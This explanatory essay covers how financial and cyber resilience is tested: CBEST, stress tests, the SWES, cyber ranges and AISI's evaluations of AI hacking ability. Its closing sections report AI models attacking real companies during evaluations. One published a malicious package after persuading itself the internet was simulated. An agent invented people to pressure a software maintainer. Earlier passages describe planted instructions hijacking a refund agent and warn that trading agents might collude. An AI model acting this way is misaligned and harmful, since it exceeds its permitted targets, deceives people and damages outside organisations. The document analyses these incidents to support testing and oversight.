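The most capable AI models can find serious vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks by themselves, according to *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026). An attack therefore takes less skill, time and money. The UK authorities warned in a joint statement that current models' cyber abilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Firms must take action to prevent AI-driven attacks*). But as of July 2026, government tests had not yet shown that models could reliably break into well-defended targets, according to the industry's trade body, UK Finance (2026).

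Readers of a CBEST result should consider how fast the attackers moved. Suppose human testers take three weeks to get from the help desk to the ledger, and the defenders notice them on the fifth day. That leaves time to stop a human attacker, but it would be far too late if an AI system could cover the same ground in an afternoon. Testers could allow for this by timing each step and repeating part of the attack at machine speed. In the same joint statement (FCA, 2026), the authorities suggest that firms consider automated defences that can keep pace.

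Slow repairs also become more dangerous. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. A year-long repair plan gives attackers a lot of time to find the same flaws as the testers.

A CBEST also examines one firm at a time, while an attacker with AI might use a flaw in common software against many firms at once. UK Finance reports that by July 2026 the Bank of England was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a similar scheme open to a wider range of firms, with an emphasis on simultaneous disruption and less time to respond. In November, the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational stress test would include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

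### When the bank runs AI agents

An AI agent is like an employee who has a valid login and reads messages from strangers all day, so CBEST's existing malicious-insider scenario is a suitable starting point for testing one. Testers would normally receive an employee's account in this scenario. With the refund agent, they could send it claims containing planted instructions and see what its permissions let them do.

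Detection may be the harder part. An employee who posts two hundred refunds at three in the morning is suspicious, but an agent might do this every night. The defenders would need to know what the agent's normal work looks like, and the test would show whether they do.

Stopping the test in time is also harder. The control group can phone a human tester, but an agent could pay out thousands of pounds before anyone answers. The bank could direct the payments to accounts it controls and set a low limit on the total. These precautions would make the test slightly less realistic, which seems acceptable.

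In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that this could change rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

### Would such a test have helped Binance?

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to the news site The Record. Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

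A threat-led test would probably have covered the interviews only in part. Intelligence companies study the methods of state-backed attackers, so they could easily have written a scenario in which someone deceives an employee this way. Carrying it out would have been harder, because luring real employees with false job offers could be unethical or illegal, and building trust over months does not fit into a 14-week attack. The control group might instead have given the testers the access that a successful deception would have gained. The test would then have examined what an intruder could do next, but not whether staff would fall for the interviews.

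Whether the test would have covered the AI tool depends on its scope. Testers concentrate on a list of systems that support important services, and a firm that thinks of an internal assistant as an office aid could easily leave it off. If the assistant can reach sensitive systems, it belongs on the list. Testers may also come across such a tool while looking for something else.

The final transfer would have been the easiest step for a test to miss. Testers would not move billions of dollars, and if they stopped as soon as they could move the money, they would not learn whether another check would have blocked the payment. They could find out by attempting a small transfer to an account the firm controls, provided that the same checks apply to small and large amounts.

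Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that the hijacked tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, firms can keep most of the existing method. They also need an accurate list of their own AI tools and what each can access, so that the control group can include the powerful ones in the test.

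## How does a financial stress test find weaknesses no firm can see alone?

A stress test, unlike a penetration test, assumes a disaster and calculates whether the firm would survive it. For a single bank, the main step is dividing one number by another.

Suppose a bank has £60bn of capital, the money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. It has £400bn of risk-weighted assets, meaning its loans and investments counted according to how risky they are. A government bond might count as zero and a business loan at its full value. The bank's capital ratio is 60 divided by 400, or 15%.

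The scenario might be a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third. Analysts work out the transmission, which is how these events turn into losses. Some borrowers lose their jobs and stop paying, and the bank sells their homes for less than they owe. If the bank loses £16bn this way, it has £44bn of capital left. Its remaining borrowers also look riskier, so its risk-weighted assets rise to £440bn although it has made no new loans. The ratio is now 44 divided by 440, or 10%, compared with 11% if only the loss is counted.

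To pass, the bank must keep its ratio above a hurdle rate, the lowest ratio the regulator will accept. If the hurdle is 8%, this bank passes with £8.8bn to spare. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) includes such results for individual banks. Elsewhere, some banks have failed soon after passing this kind of test.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to what could cause it. With £440bn of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs £35.2bn of capital to stay at 8%, so it can lose £24.8bn. The analysts look for events that could cost that much, such as a recession 50% deeper than the original, or the original recession combined with the collapse of one very large borrower. This is useful because an ordinary stress test covers only the scenario somebody chose, and people tend to choose scenarios their firm can survive.

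The same reasoning works for the refund agent. Suppose the bank would consider £5 million in false refunds a disaster. The agent can pay at most £500 per claim by itself, so it would have to pay at least 10,000 false claims to lose that much. At 4,000 claims a day, that could happen in two and a half days, so the bank would need to check for fraud at least every two days.

### Three sound plans that cannot all work

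Suppose that three investment funds each expect to need £4bn of cash in a crisis, and each plans to borrow it from the same bank, which is willing to lend £5bn in total. Each plan passes its own test because the bank could lend £4bn to any one of the funds. But together the funds need £12bn, so they have to sell assets to raise the remaining £7bn.

If all three sell the same kind of bond at once, its price will fall. If it falls by 10%, they have to sell bonds that were worth almost £7.8bn before the fall to raise £7bn. Everyone else who holds those bonds also makes a loss, and some may have to sell too.

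No fund could have found the problem by testing itself more carefully, because no fund knows what the others plan to do. The bank knows its own limit but not how many funds are relying on it. It would pass its own stress test, partly because it refuses to lend more. A regulator can find the shortfall by asking all four firms about their plans and adding up the answers.

### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

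British regulators had seen similar trouble twice in recent years. In March 2020, as Covid spread, investors around the world rushed to turn their assets into cash. In 2022, a fall in the price of gilts (UK government bonds) hit pension schemes that used liability-driven investment (LDI). These schemes invest partly with borrowed money so that their assets rise and fall with the value of the pensions they owe. Falling prices forced their LDI funds to sell gilts, and the sales drove prices down further.

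In June 2023, the Bank of England launched its system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), in which many kinds of firm responded to one shock and then to one another's responses. The Bank of England (2024) calls it the first exercise of its kind in the world. The SWES was designed to study markets, so no participant passed or failed.

About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it. They accounted for over 60% of turnover in the gilt market and more than 90% of the market for LDI that uses borrowing. The participating banks handled about 74% of banks' lending and borrowing against gilts. The organisers also interviewed around 20 other firms.

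The scenario was a geopolitical crisis followed by ten business days of market turmoil. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The extra interest investors demand for holding sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, about as much as in 2020. A mid-sized hedge fund defaulted, and several governments, including the UK's, had their credit ratings cut. Participants received a day-by-day story and the movements of about 40 prices and other market variables.

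In the first round, non-bank firms calculated how the shock would affect them each day, then explained what they would do and why. Banks described how they would treat these firms, which were their customers. The organisers added up the answers, scaled them to cover firms outside the exercise, and checked whether the participants' expectations of one another matched.

In the second round, the organisers shared their findings with the firms and made the scenario worse to reflect them. Corporate bonds lost more value, and borrowing became harder. The firms then reconsidered their plans.

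### Where expectations did not match

As prices fell, banks and clearing houses demanded about £94bn from the other firms as margin, which is security against losses. The firms met most of this by pledging bonds and other assets they already held. Many also assumed they could borrow more through repo, a short-term loan in which a fund sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back at a slightly higher price.

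More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent needs. The banks' answers implied that over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more. The Bank of England found that the banks had enough money. They held back mainly because they worried about which borrower might default next. Many also decided to lend less against the same bonds.

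This closely resembles the invented case of the three funds, except that the damage was small. Few funds needed much extra repo, and those that did could generally use cash or other sources instead. If they had entered the crisis with less cash, the same refusals could have forced them to sell gilts.

In another mismatch, members of clearing houses erred on the side of caution. Clearing houses ask their members for initial margin, a deposit against possible future losses, and raise it when markets become more volatile. The typical member expected an increase nine times as large as the clearing houses did. Members had assumed that the deposit would grow as it had in earlier crises, but the clearing houses' models already took those crises into account. After a long calm period, the same method could lead members to expect too small an increase.

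### How safe buffers put pressure on another market

The gilt market coped. Firms other than banks sold about £4.7bn of gilts, compared with about £38bn that pension schemes and LDI funds sold in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. Banks bought most of the gilts on offer, but this used up 70% of the amount they were willing to hold for customers without charging more. Another £0.5bn of long-dated gilt sales would have used up the rest.

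Corporate bonds did much worse, partly because of a safeguard introduced after 2022. Regulators had told LDI funds to keep larger buffers of assets they could pledge. In the exercise, these buffers let the funds meet their margin calls. But the funds then wanted to refill the buffers quickly, so they asked pension schemes for about £16.5bn. Many schemes raised the money by selling assets in an order they had agreed in advance, and corporate bonds were often among the first sold.

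Pension schemes and LDI funds wanted to sell about £4bn of sterling corporate bonds with good credit ratings. Insurers wanted to sell another £1.5bn, and banks and other investment funds about £1bn each. Banks were willing to hold only about £4bn for customers, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Around £3bn of the bonds had no buyer at the scenario's prices. The Bank of England calls this a "jump to illiquidity", because a market where investors can normally sell would suddenly stop working properly.

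Other investors said they would buy eventually, but many needed weeks or months. They had to check whether the companies behind the bonds were sound, and few kept spare cash for such purchases. Some would have needed repo to pay for the bonds, but the banks were reluctant to provide it.

Most sellers stuck to their plans despite lower prices in the second round, because they needed cash or wanted to get rid of particular bonds. Some insurers and pension schemes bought in the second week, but about £2bn of bonds remained unsold. The organisers found no sign of a spiral like the one in 2022, in which each price fall forced more sales.

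The buffers had worked as intended, the pension schemes had followed their plans and the banks had kept within their limits. Testing any of these separately would have given a reassuring result. The exercise is therefore good evidence that parts that work well separately can fail together, although the failure was hypothetical.

### How much weight can the results bear?

The results depend on what firms said they would do. The Bank of England acknowledges that decision-makers at banks might be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis. Firms also knew that regulators would read their answers, which may have encouraged some to sound more prudent or helpful than they would be.

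The exercise covered only two weeks and did not include large losses on banks' loans. Most participants were big firms, so the organisers had to estimate how smaller ones, particularly pension schemes, would behave. The organisers also set the prices in both rounds. The unsold bonds imply that prices would have had to fall further, but the exercise could not show how far.

Some of the findings were out of date by the time they appeared. Firms used their positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash against gilts than they borrowed. By November 2024, hedge funds were borrowing a net £50bn or so. The organisers estimated that if banks cut this lending by 10% in a similar crisis, hedge funds might sell up to £5bn more gilts. Extra sales of that size would more than double the sales in the exercise and use up the amount banks were willing to hold.

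The Bank of England judged the SWES effective, but it was assessing its own work and had no real crisis to compare the results with. The finding about repo is more persuasive than the exact sums because borrowers and lenders gave incompatible answers about the same loans.

The Bank plans to run more of this analysis on its own computer models, which would be cheaper and easier to repeat. Its report also notes that firms' behaviour under stress is hard to capture in such models. Without regular updates from the firms, the models might rely on the same assumptions that the SWES corrected.

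### Applying the method to an AI deployment

The method does not depend on bonds. A system-wide test of a two-day failure at the cloud company, which hosts refund agents for four banks, could follow the SWES in eight steps (the figures are invented):

1. Choose a service to protect instead of a firm to test. Here the service is getting refunds to customers within a week.
2. List everyone whose decisions affect the service, and estimate how much of it the participants cover. The list would include the four banks, the cloud company and any supplier the banks would turn to instead.
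3. Record everyone's position on one date, including unpaid claims, trained staff and spare computing capacity.
4. Give everyone the same scenario, day by day. The cloud company fails on Monday morning and cannot predict when it will recover.
5. Ask each participant separately what it would do and what it expects the others to do.
6. Add up the answers and look for conflicts. Each bank plans to send 30,000 claims a day to the same second AI provider, which has room for 50,000 in total. The banks want to send 120,000, so 70,000 claims a day have nowhere to go.
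7. Tell the participants about the shortage and ask again. Two banks now decide to pay small claims without checking them, which may attract fraud.
8. Change the most important assumptions, such as the length of the failure, and repeat the test when the participants' positions have changed.

The fifth and sixth steps are probably the most valuable, and they are not technically difficult. The four banks could start with a spreadsheet if they were willing to share their plans with whoever ran the test.

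Asking firms for their plans works less well if an AI agent will make the decision. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that people may be unable to understand or reliably predict how agents will act, even though agents can learn how people think. If he is right, a manager's account of what the firm's agent would do in a crisis could be badly wrong.

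However, testers can copy an agent and run the copies through the scenario hundreds of times, which they cannot do with a committee of bankers. They can record what the agent does without understanding its reasoning. They would still learn only about the situations they tried, and would have to test again whenever the firm changed the model or its instructions.

### Stress tests for operational failures

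The Bank of England's Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests (CORSTs), formerly called cyber stress tests, start with a technical failure instead of a fall in prices. They estimate how the disruption would spread and how firms would recover.

| Test | Scenario | Participants | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Corrupted payment data | Providers and users of a UK retail payment scheme | Firms should plan to reduce the harm from missed payments, not only to find another way to pay |
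| 2024 | Disruption of wholesale financial services | Providers and users of those services | Firms need a better understanding of how their own decisions affect the wider system |
| 2026 | Failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | Important firms that volunteer | Due in summer 2027 |
| 2027 | Disruption involving the most capable AI models | To be tested | None yet |

In the 2022 test, the Bank of England cites lending as an example of reducing harm. If a customer's wages do not arrive, her bank can lend her money until they do, even if it cannot repair the payment system. The bank with the refund agent could similarly give customers temporary credit when it cannot decide their claims.

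The 2024 participants supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. One issue was when a firm should disconnect from shared financial infrastructure during an incident. Disconnecting may protect the firm from an attack, but if many firms do it, payments and trades could stop even though most of the firms' systems still work. Like the banks' refusal to lend in the SWES, disconnecting can make sense for each firm but harm all of them.

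The 2026 test is closest to the refund example because it concerns a supplier that many firms share. The Bank invites important firms in rotation and brings in companies it does not regulate as observers and advisers. Including these companies is useful because the people who know most about a cloud failure may not work for a bank.

The 2027 scenario will cover how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services, according to Business Quarter. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of the most advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. As described so far, the scenario is mainly about cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, so it may reveal little about the danger that AI agents could work normally but all make the same decision.

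### When many agents decide alike

Suppose 200,000 customers each keep £10,000 at a bank and let an AI agent move the money when it finds a better account. Testers find that each agent moves its customer's money on average one day in twenty. If the agents decide independently, about 10,000 customers' money, or £100 million, will leave the bank on a typical day, and the daily total will almost always be within £3 million of that.

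Now suppose the agents all run on the same model and react to the same news. They withdraw nothing for nineteen days, then £2 billion on the twentieth. The average is still £100 million a day, and each agent still acts on one day in twenty, so a test of one agent cannot distinguish the two cases. A bank with £500 million in cash could manage steady withdrawals if new deposits kept arriving, but it would run out on the first day all the agents withdrew money together.

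Assuming independence repeats the mistake the bank made with its human approver. Unlike the agents in Vaid's experiments, agents built on the same model can act alike without seeing one another's work.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of such withdrawals in a speech in Milan in November 2026. According to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese news report on the speech, he said agents could react to interest rates or market signals and speed up bank runs that unfold within minutes. Banks and regulators might have too little time to respond. Barr also said large banks had already detected agents attempting unauthorised actions in retail accounts. He called for safeguards such as technical limits on what an agent can do and checks that the customer has agreed to a specific action.

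Barr was also concerned about traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had made a similar point in June, saying that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

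These are warnings from well-informed people, not measurements. MPs had complained that the Bank of England was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and in response the Bank told Parliament in April 2026 that it was running simulations of AI risks, with a focus on herding, as Bruce reports. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Public accounts of this work describe its aims but give no figures for how often agents act together or how far they move prices.

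Some people in the industry doubt that the danger is close. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical obstacles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that agents such as Meta's Muse will empty banks soon. Human traders also think fully agentic trading is far off, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), though they have a stake in the question because the agents would take their jobs.

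A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026 gives some support to the doubters. Business Quarter reports that, of the firms answering the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The percentages do not measure how much money the agents control, and they cover financial firms, not customers who use their own agents.

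Even restricted agents could cause a bank run if they can still move deposits. A useful test would give many agents the same bad news at the same moment and count how many transfer money. Testers could then vary the models, the customers' instructions and the timing of the news to see which differences keep the agents from acting together. If different instructions were enough to prevent this, sharing a model would be less dangerous than it appears.

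Slowing a run would require the bank to distinguish agents from customers. The Financial Policy Committee noted that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to accounts altogether. This protects the bank, but on ordinary days it also prevents customers from using an agent to find a better interest rate.

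Firms can also depend on the same AI supplier without making the same decisions. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a November analysis from the European Central Bank that found firms could share risks even when they used AI for different tasks. A flaw in one model might lead one bank to misjudge borrowers and another to miss fraud, and neither would have an obvious reason to suspect a common cause. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns about relying heavily on a few outside providers. The cloud test could show what happens when such a provider stops working, but testers would need a different scenario for one that keeps working and gives poor answers.

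### Harms that do not add up

The comparison with finance works best for things measured in the same units. The three funds' plans conflicted because each wanted pounds from the same bank, which had a limited amount to lend. Claims per day, staff hours and computing capacity are limited in much the same way. If one bank uses the second provider's spare capacity, another bank cannot use it too.

Many harms from AI are harder to measure in money than financial losses are. Suppose the four banks can respond to the cloud failure by making customers wait or by sending their claims to a new provider. Waiting could leave some people short of money for food. Sending the claims would show another company private details, such as receipts for medical treatment. A tester could put a price on each harm and add them up, but the total would depend mostly on the prices she chose.

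The capital test also has a hurdle rate, which regulators set and banks know. AI deployments have no agreed limit on how many private records they may expose or how many valid claims they may refuse. Financial testers can use decades of price data to design a severe but plausible shock, while AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years.

Central banks can sometimes stop a financial failure from spreading by lending money to cover a temporary shortage of cash. At the time of the SWES report, the Bank of England was developing a facility that would let pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds borrow directly from it against gilts in a crisis. Lending can't restore a customer's lost privacy in the same way.

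The operational tests partly solve this problem, because they do not reduce everything to a capital ratio. The Financial Policy Committee sets an impact tolerance for payments, the most disruption it considers acceptable, and revised it after the 2022 test. The bank could similarly set separate limits for delayed refunds, false payments and exposed records. It would still have to decide in advance who may choose which limit to breach if the only way to pay customers on time is to show their receipts to another company.

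## What can a cyber range show?

On a cyber range, an isolated replica of computer networks, firms have to act instead of predicting their own behaviour as they do in a stress test. Attackers can wipe a copy of a bank's ledger, which nobody would allow in a covert test of the live bank, and the organisers can restore it and repeat the attack the next morning. Wake, Black and Young (2024) describe a cheap range built on rented cloud computers in *Optimising IT security research*, and point out that a company's only real alternative is to test on its live systems.

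### How to build one

Suppose the bank wants to test how its refund office would cope with an intruder. Engineers first copy the mail server, the agent and the approver's computer. Most of the copies can be virtual machines, programs that behave like separate computers, so dozens fit on one server. The ledger is harder to copy because its software may run only on old hardware that the bank cannot spare. The engineers might write a stand-in that answers requests as the manual describes. But the real ledger stops confirming payments while it closes its books for the night. If the stand-in keeps confirming them, the range won't produce the duplicate refunds that this pause can cause.

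The engineers then add simulated users. Programs imitate customers who send claims and employees who log in, open attachments and mistype their passwords. Without this activity, the intruder would produce the only traffic on the network, and the defenders would find him too easily. The range must also be isolated from the internet and the bank's live network, so the engineers build imitations of any outside websites the exercise needs.

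Attackers and defenders work against each other while a control team runs the exercise. The control team releases events on schedule, plays outsiders such as the regulator or a journalist, and stops the exercise if something goes wrong. It also knows exactly when each attack began, so it can time the defenders' response.

Suppose a program files a test claim every minute of a ten-hour exercise. If 570 of the 600 claims go through, refunds are available 95% of the time. Attackers take over the approver's account, and the defenders detect this 40 minutes later. They report it to the "regulator" after another two hours and 20 minutes, and the ledger is correct again five hours after the takeover. Scoring several things at once matters because a team could keep every intruder out by switching the agent off before the attack, but then no customer would get a refund.

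### Locked Shields

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has run Locked Shields, the largest exercise of this kind, every year since 2010. Four nations took part in the first one. In April 2026, there were more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations (SecurityWeek, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). They formed 16 multinational teams (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) and faced about 8,000 simulated attacks (Dumitrescu, *Cybersecurity teams defend against 8,000 simulated attacks within NATO Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). Including organisers and industrial partners, almost 5,000 people were involved (EU Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026).

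The teams have to keep a country's essential systems running under real-time attack. These include a power grid, air defence and, new in 2026, an election system. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) adds that teams also deal with public communications, international law, digital forensics and national-level decisions. NATO's team, which joined Norway and Iceland in Lillehammer, therefore included legal advisers and forensic specialists as well as incident responders, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO joins Norway and Iceland for world’s largest live-fire cyber defence exercise*.

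These tasks conflict. If attackers alter the results on the election system, the engineers want to wipe the machine and restore it at once, but that would destroy evidence the forensic specialists need. The lawyers cannot advise on how the country may respond until they know who is responsible. Meanwhile, the press officer has to tell voters something within the hour. Each of them could do their own job well and still prevent another from doing theirs, and an exercise for engineers alone would not reveal this.

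Locked Shields is better as training than as measurement. The teams know when the attack is coming, and NATO's team held workshops in three countries to prepare. The staff on duty on an ordinary Sunday night would probably do worse. The organisers also change the exercise every year. In 2025 they added cloud infrastructure and "AI-driven narratives" (CCDCOE, *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace*, 2025). This keeps the exercise relevant, but it means that a higher score than last year's would not show that a team had improved.

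### Equipment that can overflow

A simulated power grid or waterworks fails only in the ways its programmers thought of. The Singapore University of Technology and Design avoids this problem with SWaT, a small working water treatment plant it built for security research. In the university's Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown, invited teams attack the plant's controls while others try to detect the attacks.

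Physical equipment can reveal when the computers' readings don't match the process they control. If an attacker makes a sensor report that a tank is half full, the controller may keep pumping until the tank overflows, even though every screen looks normal. An operator might notice by hearing the pump or looking into the tank, which a purely digital range would not allow. However, damage such as a burst pipe has to be repaired, and testers cannot reset the plant in seconds or run a hundred copies of it, so they get few repetitions. A small test plant also doesn't reproduce the town that depends on a real plant or the night shift that runs it.

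### How ranges measure AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A real intrusion can require dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI began to build its own ranges.

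One cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest range, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

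| Range and date | Model | Runs completed | Median time and cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not listed |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not listed |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not listed |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
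| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the May figures from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the rest from Constantin. The dates are publication dates.

Small numbers of runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be due to chance. The Zero Energy result is much firmer, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time.

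Averages can also hide differences between runs. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, but three of its ten runs completed all 32 and the other seven averaged about 18. It also failed to complete Cooling Tower that month, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial controls, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack machinery.

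A failed run may also mean only that the testers stopped too soon. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a corporate range and an industrial one. It finds that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount of progress, and reports no levelling off.

New ranges do not stay difficult for long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length doubles about once during the five months it takes to build a range. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer.

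### What an undefended network leaves out

AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, the institute concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Zero Energy partly fills this gap. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a route for a model to find. The models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

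But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that the public version has. The test therefore shows that the model can get through a carefully configured network when nobody is looking for it, but not how often a security team would notice and remove it. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took no more than 15.4 hours, so a team that needed a day to investigate an alarm would usually have been too late.

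The range may also have been harder to attack than many real networks. It follows many recommended practices, while the CBEST testers kept finding plain-text passwords and excessive permissions at real banks. It also probably gave the models fewer employees to deceive.

Researchers have begun to add defenders to cyber ranges. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time on undefended ranges, depending on the scenario. With AI defenders, their success rates fell to between 0% and 55%. On a military range with 15 machines, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack in 48 minutes without losing a machine. On a corporate range, the attackers took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines, but the defender did not stop them.

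The study identifies monitoring as the critical variable, and reports that the AI defenders repeated security mistakes familiar from human teams. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) similarly finds that AI attackers leave warning signs when they face defences. It also describes current models as far from reliable, but Zero Energy has since made that assessment out of date. The finding about warning signs may still hold, but Zero Energy could not test it because nobody was there to look for them.

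AI can also help defenders before an attack. AISI had models search for weaknesses in a staging copy of a computing platform, with defences that mirrored those of the live one. One model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The search cost less than £150, and the whole project less than £1,000.

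An AI agent can also be the target. CAISI's simulated offices, where an agent encountered instructions planted to hijack it, were in effect small ranges with no human defenders. The bank could go further by putting the refund agent on its range with the approver and the fraud team, then giving the attackers control of the agent halfway through the day. The exercise would show whether anyone can tell that the agent has been hijacked and isn't just busy.

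### When the models reached real companies

To measure cyber ability, testers tell a model to break into a system, usually after switching off the safeguards meant to stop it from carrying out cyberattacks. The test's safety then depends heavily on keeping the model inside the range. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

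OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's models did not have to escape, because the misunderstanding with its testing partner Irregular had left the range open to the internet. The prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet connection and did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

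The models responded differently to signs that their environment was real. Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company it was attacking was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran that transcript from intermediate points, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance.

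Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that the internet it was using wasn't real. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

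In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It revised this view in its September assessment, blaming biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote.

The later view is more convincing. In reruns, stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that a particular target was live stopped it from using its original route. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time three turns later.

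An incident at AISI supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's connection was open by accident, but AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

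Some of AISI's prompts had wrongly led the agents to think that the task had no legitimate solution, and the testers had not told them to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so mistakes in the prompts cannot explain all of the misbehavior.

### The test was a sociotechnical system too

Several safeguards could have stopped Anthropic's incidents, but they failed for related reasons. Anthropic wrote its prompts assuming that the network was closed, and neither company had checked every route to the internet. In Leveson's terms, both companies and the models had a wrong picture of the system they were acting on, and nothing corrected it. Trying to open an ordinary web page from inside the range would probably have revealed the mistake.

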